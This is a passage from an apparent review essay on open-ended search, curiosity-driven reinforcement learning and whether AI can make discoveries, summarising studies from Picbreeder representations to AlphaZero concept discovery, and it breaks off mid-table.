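Without personalities, the agents' pictures were barely more varied than random ones, though they were more often recognisable. The agents kept choosing the same parents and published dozens of near-copies. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, did worse than 2.5 Pro and kept refining one idea more often. Adding a thousand invented personalities brought the variety close to that of the human archive, but 10 to 20% of those pictures were unrecognisable noisy patterns, which help the score. In a smaller group, one agent whose personality was to seek the colour of terracotta made many almost identical reddish squares.

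On this evidence, language models help to reject obviously dull ideas but are much worse at jumping to very different ones. The agents tended to refine an idea when people would have moved on.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

The argument so far has been about what a search can reach. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley (2025) claim that the route a search takes also affects what the resulting network is like.

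A Picbreeder network takes a pixel's x and y coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs a colour. Running it on every pixel produces a picture that shows everything the network can do. Each unit inside the network also outputs a number for every pixel, so one can draw a picture of each unit too. These pictures show how the network builds up its output, which is not feasible to see in a language model.

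Kumar and colleagues took a skull image that Picbreeder's visitors had bred. They started with a network that had the same layout as the skull's network but random weights, then trained it by gradient descent to match the original's colour at every pixel. The two skulls look identical.

Inside the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and features such as the eyes and mouth have separate units. In the trained network, most units show irregular patches, and the two sides don't become symmetric until the output.

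A second test varied one weight at a time. In the Picbreeder network, changing one weight opened and closed the mouth, and changing another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing any weight distorted the picture in a meaningless way. The researchers showed the most flattering examples for both networks and published the rest.

A simple face shows how this can happen. One network could compute each pixel's distance from the centre line and draw an eye wherever that distance is 1, which puts an eye on each side. Another could draw one eye at x = 1 and use different units to draw a second at x = −1. Both networks produce the same face, but changing a weight that controls eye size resizes both eyes in the first network and only one in the second.

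Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation fractured, because the network stores one idea as several disconnected copies. It is also entangled if things that should be independent affect each other, for example if enlarging the left eye bends the mouth. They hypothesise that training a network towards a fixed objective tends to produce such fractured entangled representations, and they expect these to make it harder for the network to generalise, create anything new and keep learning. The ideal is a unified factored representation, with each idea stored once and kept separate from the others.

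This is another form of the incentive argument, because both kinds of network produce the same colours and so have the same loss. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the same point formally with two representations that match on everything observed but differ when somebody intervenes.

### Does it matter outside Picbreeder?

A network may spread an idea tidily over several units, so that single units look messy. To check for this, Kumar and colleagues also tried combinations of units, and changed many weights at once in random directions. The trained skull still fell apart, and the Picbreeder skull still changed in sensible ways.

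A more serious objection is that a network trained on one picture doesn't need to learn that skulls are symmetric, because it only has to draw one skull. A network trained on a million skulls might well store symmetry once, since that would take less capacity. Kumar and colleagues accept that this could happen and suggest testing it, but they didn't run the experiment. They reply that there will always be little data at the frontier of knowledge, which is where people most want new ideas from AI.

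They also look for signs of fracture in large models. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace every other number in a list but could not do the same with words, and it could draw a man with an extra thumb but not an ape with an extra thumb.

These examples don't settle much. A model might fail with apes just because it has seen fewer pictures of ape hands. When a newer model stops making a mistake, Kumar and colleagues say that the fracture may still be there. The skull shows that this is possible, but then no improvement in a model's output could count against the hypothesis. The only decisive evidence would come from inside large models, which nobody can yet fully map.

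### Is the goal to blame?

Even for the skull, the two networks differed in more than whether the search had a goal. The Picbreeder network had grown from a tiny one. People tend to like symmetrical pictures, and symmetry appeared in the network's ancestry long before the skull did, so later features could build on it. Visitors also chose among randomly altered networks, so networks whose pictures were spoiled by changes to their weights had poor-looking offspring and tended to die out. Changing the weights is therefore a test that the Picbreeder skull's ancestors had already passed many times.

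Woolley and Stanley, in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, come closer to isolating the effect of having a goal. They used Picbreeder's kind of evolution but with the finished pictures as explicit targets, and the resulting networks had many more units and connections than the originals. This suggests that having a target causes some of the damage, although the experiment also removed the people who chose the pictures. In experiments by Earle and colleagues, AI agents chose the pictures instead and also bred a skull. Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* reports that this skull changed more smoothly than the one from gradient descent, so human taste may not be essential.

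Other work suggests that a network can be trained toward a fixed target and still be tidy. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, trained networks on Picbreeder images and repeatedly removed one of any two units that behaved almost identically, retraining after each round. In one case this reduced 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining units were clearly more symmetrical. The researchers then changed each weight slightly and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed, say, a skull. Networks produced by three standard ways of removing weights scored zero on every image, while theirs always scored above zero. The score is a rough measure because it can't distinguish a sensible change from no visible change. The benefit depended on having the right number of layers, which varied by picture, and was weaker for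 photographs with busy backgrounds.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, leave the network's layout alone and change the objective:

loss = task loss + λ × compression error

A second network compresses the activity of the first through a narrow bottleneck and reconstructs it, and the compression error measures how far the reconstruction is from the original. In one version, the bottleneck reduces a unit's values at all 65,536 pixels of a butterfly to two numbers. Symmetrical patterns are much easier to compress than patchy ones, so reducing the error favours regular patterns in the first network. The second network trains only on the parts it already reconstructs best, so that it doesn't learn to reconstruct the irregular ones. The butterfly looked nearly the same as before, but the units that produced it were visibly more orderly.

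They also tested whether order is useful, on division modulo 97, which is arithmetic on a clock with 97 hours. A small transformer typically memorises its training problems quickly and only much later learns to solve new ones, a pattern called grokking. In one ordinary run, it fitted the training problems in under 1,000 steps and needed about 79,000 to solve the rest. With the compression penalty, the typical run took about a twelfth as many steps.

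Stanley and Lehman also co-wrote this paper, which concludes that open-ended search may not be necessary for well-organised networks. The grokking result is the best evidence so far that good organisation speeds up learning. But the new problems were of the same kind as the training problems, and the researchers found their settings by trial and error on very small networks. They have not yet shown that a better-organised network learns a different task faster.

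## Does learning without a task help with tasks that come later?

Researchers have tested this mainly on curious agents, in video games and with simulated robots. Most tests follow Tolman's design, in which the agent first explores with only its own reward, then researchers give it a task and measure how well it does the task or how fast it learns it. The first large study mostly skipped the second phase and measured what score a curious agent would get by accident.

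### Curiosity with the score hidden

Burda and colleagues ran their noisy-television test as part of a study of 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. The agents trained only on a reward for surprise, and the researchers recorded the game score separately. They also hid the signal that a game had ended, because it can reveal the task. In *Breakout*, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, an agent can reach a high score even if its only reward is one point for every moment it stays alive.

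Curious agents that used Pathak's action filter outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games, and agents that predicted the features of a fixed random network did so in 70%. Random play is a weak baseline, and in a few games, such as *Ice Hockey*, curious agents scored below it. But in some games, they scored nearly as high as agents trained to maximize the score.

*Breakout* shows how this can happen. As the ball hits more bricks, the remaining pattern gets more complicated, so good play leads to pictures the agent can't yet predict. Losing brings back the full wall, which the agent has seen many times. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers use novelty to lead players on. If so, the result depends partly on how games are designed, and it may not carry over to a place like a warehouse, where nobody has arranged for novelty to lead to useful work.

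The researchers also ran a real transfer test in *Super Mario Bros.* They trained agents by curiosity on the first level, had them explore another level, still with no score, and compared them with agents new to the game. Earlier experience helped a lot on the second level, which has the same daytime colours. It helped less on the third, which is set at night, and agents that predicted random features gained nothing there.

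### A bonus that mostly helped in one game

Engineers usually add curiosity to a task as a bonus. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) tested whether such bonuses help beyond *Montezuma's Revenge*, the game researchers had mostly used to develop them. They added each of four bonuses (two kinds of pseudo-count, the action-filter reward and random network distillation) to the same learning program and trained it on 60 Atari games. They compared the results with the program's ordinary method, which takes the action it rates best and, after an early period, a random one about once in a hundred moves.

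In *Montezuma's Revenge* the bonuses greatly raised scores. After 50 million frames, the ordinary agent averaged 553 points and the agent with random network distillation averaged 2,790. On six other games that researchers had classed as hard to explore, the bonuses had no visible benefit, and the ordinary agent clearly scored higher at *Gravitar*. Across all 60 games, the bonuses raised some scores and lowered others by about as much. Tuning two of the bonuses on five other games didn't change this, and neither did training for a billion frames, although random network distillation kept improving at *Montezuma's Revenge*.

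Ali Taïga and colleagues suspect that better learning programs have made the bonuses redundant. Their program replays important moments from its memory more often than ordinary ones, so it can learn from a rare reward without a bonus for going back to it.

This result is evidence against curiosity as a general aid to playing Atari games, but it is only weak evidence about learning without a task, because these agents always had the game score as well. A curiosity bonus should matter most when rewards are rare, and in Burda and colleagues' nine-room maze, agents without curiosity did not reach the rewarded room in any trial. The Atari result suggests that such cases are less common than the attention given to one game had made them seem.

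### Do curious agents play like people?

A game score also leaves out much of what people do in a game, so Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) compared agents with human players in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*. They recorded seven agents in three Atari games and five in *Minecraft*, over two billion steps in total. Some agents trained on the task reward, some on curiosity and some on both, while one acted at random and one did nothing. The researchers calculated three intrinsic quantities from the recordings, without training any agent to increase them.

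To make this possible, they shrank every picture to 8 by 8 squares with four levels of brightness. Similarity to people was then

similarity = distinct pictures that both saw / distinct pictures that either saw

The table shows how strongly each quantity correlated with task reward and with similarity to people across the 26 pairs of agent and game. A correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement.

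| Quantity | Correlation with similarity to people | Correlation with task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of pictures seen (input entropy) | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Task reward | 0.67 | 1 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |

Agents that saw a wide spread of pictures were more like people than agents with high scores were. I think the correlations slightly overstate the case for the intrinsic quantities, because the agent that did nothing was the least like people in every game and also had the lowest intrinsic scores. The overlap with people was also never more than 3.5%. In *Minecraft* the random agent saw the widest spread of pictures, probably because turning the camera at random keeps producing new views.

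Seeing a wide range of images does not guarantee a good score. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent trained using random network distillation without the task reward saw a wider range of images than one trained using both, but collected only a twentieth as much reward.

### Keep the policy, or keep the experience?

*URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) turned the two-phase test into a standard benchmark, the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark. It has three simulated bodies (a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a robot arm) with four tasks each. An agent gets two million steps without a task and then 100,000 steps to learn one. It gets the full score if it does as well as an agent trained on the task for two million steps.

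One study tested eight methods, including surprise, disagreement, random network distillation and the skill-learning method from *Diversity is All You Need*. The best reached 40 to 70% of the maximum score. When agents received exact positions and speeds, a network that started with random weights did about as well after 100,000 steps of training as most of the pretrained ones. Pretraining helped more when agents worked from camera images, so part of its benefit came from learning to interpret images. The skill-learning methods did worse as a group than the others.

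Oddly, in 9 of 18 comparisons, exploring for longer made no difference to later learning or made it worse. This may be because the benchmark keeps the explorer's policy and adjusts it to the task. A walker that has spent two million steps learning to move in surprising ways may need to unlearn much of that behavior before it can learn to stand still.

Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, kept the experience instead and threw the policy away. Their method has three steps:

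1. Collect a record of what a curious agent did and what happened, with no rewards in it.
2. Choose a task and write its reward next to every step in the record.
3. Train a new policy on the record alone, with no further practice.

If the walker lurches forward at some point in the record, that step gets a high reward when the task is walking and a low one when the task is standing. The same record can be used for both tasks.

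Researchers collected a million steps of data from a curious walker and a million from a walker that was learning to stand. Policies trained on the curious walker's data scored 106% more on average over four tasks (standing, walking, running and flipping). Policies trained on the other walker's data did well at standing but badly at the other three tasks. The narrowness of standing doesn't fully explain this, because with another simulated body, data from an agent learning to run forwards didn't help a new policy run backwards. Adding a curiosity reward during that training didn't fix the problem.

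When the researchers replaced a quarter of the data recorded during the task with data from curiosity-driven exploration, new policies trained on the mixture did nearly as well on the other tasks as policies trained only on exploration data. This may be the most practical result in the section, since a company that already has a working robot could let it explore for a quarter of its time.

Curiosity did not always produce the best data. For the robot arm, random movement worked better than any of the eight intrinsic rewards, because the curious agents explored positions far outside the area where the tasks took place. Running was also hard to learn from any of the recorded data.

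An agent can also carry a world model into later tasks. In 2021, the hard tasks in *URLB* were the ones with camera images, but *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) reports near-perfect scores on them from agents that had learned a world model. The paper adds that the benchmark makes this easier than it should be, because it tests the agent in almost the same environment the agent explored.

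### Twenty-four rewards in one agent

These studies used different learning programs, so it is hard to tell how much of a result comes from the intrinsic reward. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) built 24 intrinsic rewards into one agent based on DreamerV3, which learns a world model and trains its policy on sequences the model generates (called training in imagination). Nine of the rewards are for curiosity (surprise, uncertainty or learning progress), four are for visiting rarely visited situations, and eleven are for control, through empowerment or skills that an observer can tell apart.

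The reward directly affects only where the agent goes, not how the world model learns from what the agent finds, so the comparison is between kinds of experience. Keller and colleagues also tried three ways of learning representations. The standard DreamerV3 reconstructs each observation in full. Another version predicts the representation of the next observation, and a third matches the model's internal state to the representation of the current one. Like JEPA, the last two can leave out detail.

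In the simplest test, the agent explored for a million steps in each of 25 standard control tasks, such as balancing and walking, and received readings from its own body. A separate task policy then learned entirely from experience simulated by the world model, with no practice at the task. With many of the intrinsic rewards, the policy did as well as one trained on the task itself. This method is called zero-shot control, though the name is a little generous because the agent recorded the task's rewards while it explored, and a predictor trained on those records supplied the rewards for the task policy. The explorer and the world model did not use the task's rewards.

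The result was much weaker in Craftax Classic, a fast version of Crafter, the two-dimensional game from the *OMNI* experiment. The agents saw only images and explored for five million steps, and the best one scored 51% as high as an agent trained on the task. Rewarding plain surprise worked very well, while many of the rewards for rare situations or for control did no better than acting at random. Images alone don't explain the drop, since the walker did well with images too. In Craftax an agent has to gather materials, combine them and use the result to get better materials. A policy that learns in imagination can only learn the steps that the model predicts correctly.

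### A curious walker against a standing one

Keller and colleagues repeated the comparison with an agent that learns to stand, this time using world models. Both agents spent a million steps in the walker's world. New policies for standing, walking and running then learned inside each agent's model, and the researchers calculated

gain = 100 × (score from the curious agent's model − score from the standing agent's model) / score of an agent trained on the task

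An agent trained on walking scores about 944. If the curious model led to a score of 700 and the standing model to 400, the gain would be about 32. A positive gain means that curiosity beat training on standing, but not that it beat training on walking.

Curiosity rewards gave the largest gains, averaged over walking and running. Rewards for control did much worse with images than with body readings. The best way of learning representations also depended on the input. Matching the current observation could work very well with body readings, but with images, reconstruction worked better alongside curiosity rewards.

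A harder test used a robot arm in a simulated kitchen, and the results depended on the object. Random network distillation led to success with the microwave every time. None of the 24 intrinsic rewards led to success with a hinged cabinet, and only one led to any success with a particular burner, in 20% of attempts.

### How much practice does it save?

The agents in these tests never practised the later task. To find out whether pretraining speeds up practice, Keller and colleagues kept the world model and the stored experience, replaced the task policy with a new one and let the agent practise the task. In Craftax, the best pretraining reward was Never Give Up, which multiplies how new a situation is in the current episode by how new it is over the agent's lifetime. After 500,000 steps of practice, the pretrained agent scored 15.8 and an agent without pretraining scored 5.9. The agent without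 pretraining needed about 3.1 million steps to reach 15.8, so pretraining saved about 2.6 million steps of practice.

However, the agent had already explored for five million steps. If a step of exploration takes as many resources as a step of practice, pretraining used more than it saved on this one task. It would save resources overall with a second task in the same world if that task gained as much. It could also be worthwhile sooner if rewards are harder to obtain than steps, for example because a person has to judge each attempt.

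Keller and colleagues think Never Give Up did well because it adds a memory to the world model's own. That may be right, but their version trains the policy on imagined sequences of only 15 steps, so during that training the short-term part of the memory covers at most 15 steps, far fewer than it takes to make a pickaxe.

More complicated rewards were often no better than simpler ones. The table gives the gain from pretraining, measured after practice, as a percentage of a task-trained agent's score. Each figure is an average over nine combinations of setting and representation.

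| Simpler reward | Gain | More complicated relatives | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain surprise | 17.7 | Surprise with the action filter | 12.8 |
| | | Surprise based on distant future states | 0.8 |
| Disagreement | 19.8 | Two other estimates of information gain | 18.0 and 10.7 |
| Random network distillation | 20.1 | Never Give Up | 23.8 |
| Distance from past experience | −1.7 | The same idea with learned prototypes (Proto-RL) | 25.8 |

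Proto-RL, which rewards visits to rare situations, has the highest number here. Keller and colleagues call curiosity the strongest family, but they use a different measure. They ranked all 24 rewards in six tests, took the best four from each family, and scaled the ranks from 0 to 100. Curiosity averaged 83, rare situations 65 and control 53. The four curiosity rewards were the best of nine, while the family for rare situations had only four, so its weak members counted too. Control came last even though its four were the best of eleven.

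Rewards for control had another disadvantage in this experiment. Methods that learn skills could let a later task begin with the most suitable one, but here the task policy doesn't receive the skills, so these methods could help only through the experience they collected. Keller and colleagues withheld the skills to keep the comparison fair, and they suggest testing world models that include them.

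### When more imagined practice hurts

Once an agent has a world model, it can practice in imagination without taking steps in the real environment. Keller and colleagues tested whether more of this practice is better, using seven of the best rewards. They trained the task policy inside the frozen world model for 5,000, 50,000 or 500,000 updates before any real practice.

For the walker, more imagined practice improved both the starting score and the score after real practice. In Craftax, the starting score rose up to 50,000 updates and then leveled off, while the score after real practice got worse and was much worse at 500,000 updates.

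Their explanation is that the model may be accurate about familiar situations but poor about the ones that lead to further progress. Suppose the explorer often collected wood but almost never made a stone pickaxe. Practice inside its model would make the policy very good at collecting wood, but a policy that strongly favors certain actions is slow to try others. The walker doesn't have this problem, perhaps because standing, walking and running all depend on the same physics, which it can learn in a million steps.

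This fits the finding from *URLB* that longer pretraining often didn't help, and the success of policies trained from scratch on data collected by curious agents. Collected data seems to carry over to new tasks better than learned policies do. This conclusion is tentative because the studies differ in many other ways, but it is a good reason to restart the policy when the task changes.

No intrinsic reward is best everywhere. The best choice depends on the environment, on whether the agent receives images or body readings, and on how it learns its representations. In Craftax, for instance, the rewards for control worked better with the two methods that don't reconstruct images, while the other families of rewards worked better with reconstruction. Curiosity with reconstruction is a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know the later task. But the main reason to explore without a task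 is that one doesn't know what will come later, and the evidence so far doesn't let anyone predict how much a given reward will help in a new kind of world.

### Is the agent just learning its current world?

In *Agent-centric learning*, Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025) call intrinsic motivation a "band-aid fix" because it still ties learning to the current environment. An agent that seeks novelty tries to see all of that environment, and one that seeks learning progress tries to model it accurately, so either may fit itself to details that don't hold elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues also say that such an agent develops its representations only as far as they help it collect reward.

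Their example comes from *Minecraft*. An agent that seeks control over its surroundings might build a perfect wooden fortress in a forest but be helpless after moving to a desert. An agent that had learned about building techniques and materials could make a shelter in either place.

The experiments support the complaint about environments. In *URLB* and in Keller and colleagues' tests, the later task takes place in the world the agent has already explored, with the same body and physics, and only the reward changes. When the world changed a little, as in *Super Mario Bros.* at night, some of the benefit disappeared. The world-model agents that did well on *URLB* also benefited from pretraining when researchers altered the look and physics of the environment, but the tests still used versions of the same robots.

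The complaint about representations is weaker. The world model in Keller and colleagues' agent learns by reconstructing or predicting observations, and the curiosity reward does not directly affect what the model represents. It is also unclear what an agent could learn from except its environment. Some of what it learns there will be general, such as how heavy things fall. One fairly simple answer to the complaint is to have the agent explore many different worlds, as POET's walkers did with their obstacle courses.

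Zhou and colleagues would rather change the objective. They propose that an agent should seek control over its own knowledge, which they call representational empowerment:

RepEmp(Z) = max I(Z′; ω | Z)

Here Z is the agent's library of knowledge, ω is a series of changes it could make to the library, and Z′ is the library that results. This is ordinary empowerment with changes to the library in place of actions. If the agent can predictably turn its library into any of four different ones, the empowerment is 2 bits.

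One example is an agent that learns to play melodies and stores short programs, such as one that raises the pitch and one that repeats a pattern. The agent can merge "up" and "down" into a single "move" program, or combine "arpeggio" with "repeat" to get a repeated arpeggio. A library of such parts scores well because it can change in many predictable ways. A single huge network that can produce any melody scores badly because small changes to it have unpredictable effects.

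Counting possible changes has the same weakness as counting results in the world, since a library could be turned into thousands of different melodies that nobody wants to hear. Zhou and colleagues guard against this by having the agent consider a new program for the library only after it has proved useful in some task. Their agent is given one task after another throughout its life. That may be a sensible way to prepare for new tasks, but it relies on people to keep supplying them, which learning without a task was supposed to avoid.

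## Can AI discover what people have not?

The agents in those tests learned to walk, open a microwave and make tools in a game. People could already do all of these things, so the results are evidence about transfer, not discovery. The claim that training on a task can't produce knowledge people lack needs a harder test.

"Knowledge people lack" could mean something nobody has found yet. That is a low bar, which a pocket calculator clears by multiplying two long numbers that nobody has multiplied before. It could also mean something people could not have found without the machine, which is hard to prove because nobody can rerun history without it. Or it could mean something people can't understand even after the machine has found it. A discovery can easily fit one of these meanings but not another. For example, mathematicians might miss a proof for a century and then follow it in an afternoon.

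### Novel or good

Richard Sutton thinks that generative AI, the most widely used kind of AI, can't make discoveries at all. Generative AI systems, such as language models and image generators, learn from a huge number of examples to produce more of the same kind. Sutton begins *AI Creativity and Discovery*, a talk he recorded for a SAIR Foundation workshop in 2026, with an old joke about a reviewer who calls a piece of work both novel and good, but adds that the good parts aren't novel and the novel parts aren't good. He thinks this describes generative AI. Its output is good when it follows the examples, because the examples were good, but it departs from them only at random. Such a departure is called a hallucination when the user wanted a fact.

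Sutton says discovery takes variation, evaluation and selective retention, which means trying many things, seeing which work and keeping those. He finds this pattern in natural selection, the scientific method and reinforcement learning. A generative model's output varies because it is partly random, but a model trained by supervised learning has no way to evaluate its output as it runs. "The novelty flickers into existence", he says, and is then lost if nobody recognises its value. A person can evaluate the output, for example by picking the best of ten pictures, but then the person and the machine have made the discovery together. He argues that a machine needs an explicit goal, such as checkmate or a finished proof, to discover things alone.

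Evaluating attempts and keeping the good ones can make a large difference. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and a model gets each step right 90% of the time. The chance that it writes the whole proof correctly in one go is 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 in 10⁴⁶. Now suppose something checks each step, keeps the right ones and makes the model retry the wrong ones. The model will finish after about 1,111 single-step attempts on average, although it is no better at guessing. This assumes the checker can tell whether a step leads toward a proof, which in practice is much harder than telling whether the step is valid.

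Sutton doesn't claim to have invented the three steps. The psychologist Donald Campbell proposed in 1960 that creativity works by blind variation and selective retention, and Simonton, in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, writes that more than half a century of argument has not settled whether this is right. Gabora (2011), in *An Analysis of the ‘Blind Variation and Selective Retention’ Theory of Creativity*, examined the theory using Picasso's sketches for *Guernica*. Part of the dispute is over the word "blind". Simonton proposes to describe each idea by how likely the person was to think of it, how useful it turned out to be, and how much the person knew about its usefulness beforehand. Sutton accepts that variation is always partly informed, since a good scientist doesn't pick theories at random, but he says the blind part is what corresponds to discovery.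 It follows, oddly, that if a model had learned enough from human writing to find a new theorem in ten guesses instead of ten million, its search would have been less blind, but the theorem would be just as new.

Sutton's list of AI systems that make discoveries also poses some difficulty for his argument. It includes AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, AlphaProof, which proves theorems, and Claude Code, which writes programs. An unsigned commentary, The Context's *Sutton Says Supervised Generative AI Can't Discover. Half of That Holds* (2026), objects that Claude Code is a language model connected to tools that run and test its code, so it shows that a language model can be part of a system that discovers things. Sutton had already partly conceded this by saying that some language models have additions that take them beyond supervised learning, and that his criticism applies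 only to the extent that they rely on supervised learning.

AlphaFold is the more awkward case because it learned largely by supervised learning, from protein structures that laboratories had measured, yet it went on to predict structures that nobody had measured. Its predictions were usually good. The crucial difference from a language model is probably that AlphaFold learned from measurements of nature, whereas a language model learns to imitate text that people wrote. Supervised learning can therefore go beyond what people know when its answers come from measurements.

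### The era of experience

Sutton proposes that AI should learn from its own experience. *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (Sutton, 2025) presents ideas from *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a paper he wrote with David Silver. Sutton and Silver expect AI to move from learning only from human data to learning through its own interactions and observations. In a lecture described in NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), Sutton showed a video of an infant crawling around a play area and examining toys. He said people can generate new knowledge through experience in this way and language models cannot.

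In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton describes a life as a stream of sensations, actions and rewards. In his view, an agent's knowledge consists of predictions about that stream, such as what will happen if it takes a certain action. The agent can check each prediction against what happens and correct it. A language model instead learns what a person would say. Its training doesn't define the right thing to say, so Sutton thinks the model has nothing to check its knowledge against.

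Patel suggested a compromise in which a model first learns from human text and then from experience. A model that already has some idea of how to approach a problem will sometimes succeed, and it can learn from each success. Sutton replied that starting from human knowledge did not have to be bad in principle, but that in practice it always had been, because researchers get locked into it and lose to methods that rely on experience and computing power. Patel also pointed out that language models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton said that mathematics was different, because a model can have the goal of finding a proof, and working out the consequences of assumptions is more like planning than learning about the physical world.

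### How an imitator can beat its teachers

Even without evaluation, a model that imitates people may be better than any of the people it imitates. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) describes five ways this can happen. A model that always gives the typical answer averages out people's random errors. It can also answer questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about insects like an entomologist, because people tend to write about what they know. It may combine facts that no single person has, or fit a pattern in recorded observations that people overlooked. It may also use knowledge that people have but can't put into words.

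Combining facts is the most interesting of these for discovery, and Cunningham proves that it works in a simple model. Suppose a plant's height depends on sun, water and fertiliser. Sun adds 5 cm to the average height, and its absence subtracts 5 cm. The effect is 2 cm for water and 1 cm for fertiliser. One gardener has grown plants with all three and plants without water, while another has grown plants with all three and plants without fertiliser. Each makes the best available guess about untried combinations, which in Cunningham's model means dividing an effect equally between causes that the gardener can't separate.

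| Plant gets | True height (cm from average) | First gardener | Second gardener | Model trained on both gardeners' records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun, water, fertiliser | +8 | +8 | +8 | +8 |
| Sun, fertiliser | +4 | +4 | +1 | +4 |
| Sun, water | +6 | +2 | +6 | +6 |
| Sun only | +2 | −2 | −1 | +2 |

Neither gardener can work out what happens with sun alone, and averaging their guesses gives the wrong answer too. The model gets it right because it learns the effect of water from the first gardener's records and the effect of fertiliser from the second's.

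This depends on the gardeners recording only what they saw. Cunningham conjectures that if each had also written down a guess for every other plant, the model would learn something like the average of their beliefs. It would then predict −1.5 cm for a plant with only sun and be wrong even about the plants that one of them had grown.

Cunningham also separates several standards for calling a machine superhuman. The machine might have a smaller error than the average person, than the best single person or, by the strictest standard, than whoever does best on each question. Reducing noise and pooling specialists' knowledge can meet the easier standards, but the strictest requires combining facts, finding overlooked patterns or using unspoken knowledge. In 2023 he knew of no clear example of a question that a language model could answer but no person could. He thought a model might translate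 between two languages that no one person speaks, but had not seen this confirmed.

He also suggests that how you ask may matter. Suppose a model trained on astronomical records had picked up a cycle that astronomers had missed. If asked where Venus will be on 16 June, it should give the same wrong answer an astronomer would. If given the start of a record, "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", it should continue with the true position. This case is hypothetical, and the network that predicted simulated orbits so well had not found the law behind them. But a model could contain a discovery that direct questions don't reveal.

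### Chess without the blunders

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested imitation on chess. They took about a billion games from the website Lichess and trained small transformers to predict the next character of the game record, which amounts to predicting the moves. They trained each model only on games between players below a certain rating, and never gave it the rules, a picture of the board or a reward.

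The difference came from the temperature, a setting that controls how a model picks from its predictions. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each move as often as it thinks a player would. Near zero, it almost always picks the most likely move. Suppose that in some position every player finds the best move 40% of the time and makes each of six different mistakes 10% of the time. At a temperature of 1, the model will blunder 60% of the time. Near zero, it will almost always play the best move, because each mistake is less common. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a majority vote. They prove that, in their setting, a perfect imitator can't beat the best of its teachers on average at a temperature of 1, but can at a low temperature.

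| Highest rating among the players it learned from | Model's rating, temperature near zero |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 1,500 |
| 1,300 | About 1,500 |
| 1,500 | No better than its best players |

Each model was rated on 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. For the model that learned from the weakest players, lowering the temperature raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. Most of the benefit came from large improvements in a few positions, as one would expect if the models were mainly avoiding blunders.

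The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not improve in the same way. Zhang and colleagues think that a player rated 1,000 is roughly a 1,500 player who makes many random mistakes, but that a 1,500 player isn't a 2,000 player who makes random mistakes. They found that moves in common positions became less varied as the rating limit rose. Voting can't correct an error that nearly everyone makes or choose a good move that nobody considers. Zhang and colleagues say their result is not evidence that a model could find solutions a human expert could not devise.

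Imitating people's judgements differs from imitating their moves because, as Cunningham points out, people can often recognise a good picture or a persuasive text without being able to make one. In work he cites, a model trained on people's ratings of summaries wrote summaries that people preferred to human-written ones 70% of the time, though he adds that the human writers may not have been aiming at the same thing. Such ratings, which also come from people, give a language model the evaluation step that Sutton says is missing. But an evaluator copied from people will mark down a brilliant idea if people would have marked it down.

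### Move 37 and a bishop's detour

In 2016 AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, played the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game astonished Lee and the commentators, but turned out to be exceptionally strong. AlphaGo had started by imitating human games, then played against itself and learned from who won. Because the result of a game doesn't depend on what anybody thinks of the moves, AlphaGo could come to prefer a move that the players it had imitated would have rejected.

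AlphaZero, its successor, started without any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could still find many human chess concepts in its network. The unfamiliar part of what it learned is harder to identify, because any description of it will use words for ideas that people already have.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for it inside the network. When AlphaZero considers a position, it explores many possible continuations and settles on the best. They compared its chosen line of play with a worse line that it had considered, and looked for a vector v, a list of weights on the network's internal numbers, that solved

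minimise ‖v‖₁, such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every move t

Here z⁺ₜ is the network's internal representation t moves into the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ is its counterpart in the worse line. The inequality requires the score v · z to be at least as high along the chosen line as along the worse one. Keeping ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, small favors vectors that use few of the network's numbers. Another version reverses the inequality to find things that AlphaZero avoids.

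Most vectors found this way are useless or represent something people already know, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. For each concept, they took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the final version in positions involving the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and checked whether it improved on others. These requirements removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then kept only concepts that were easier to reconstruct from the network's representations of AlphaZero's own games than from its representations of grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

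Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
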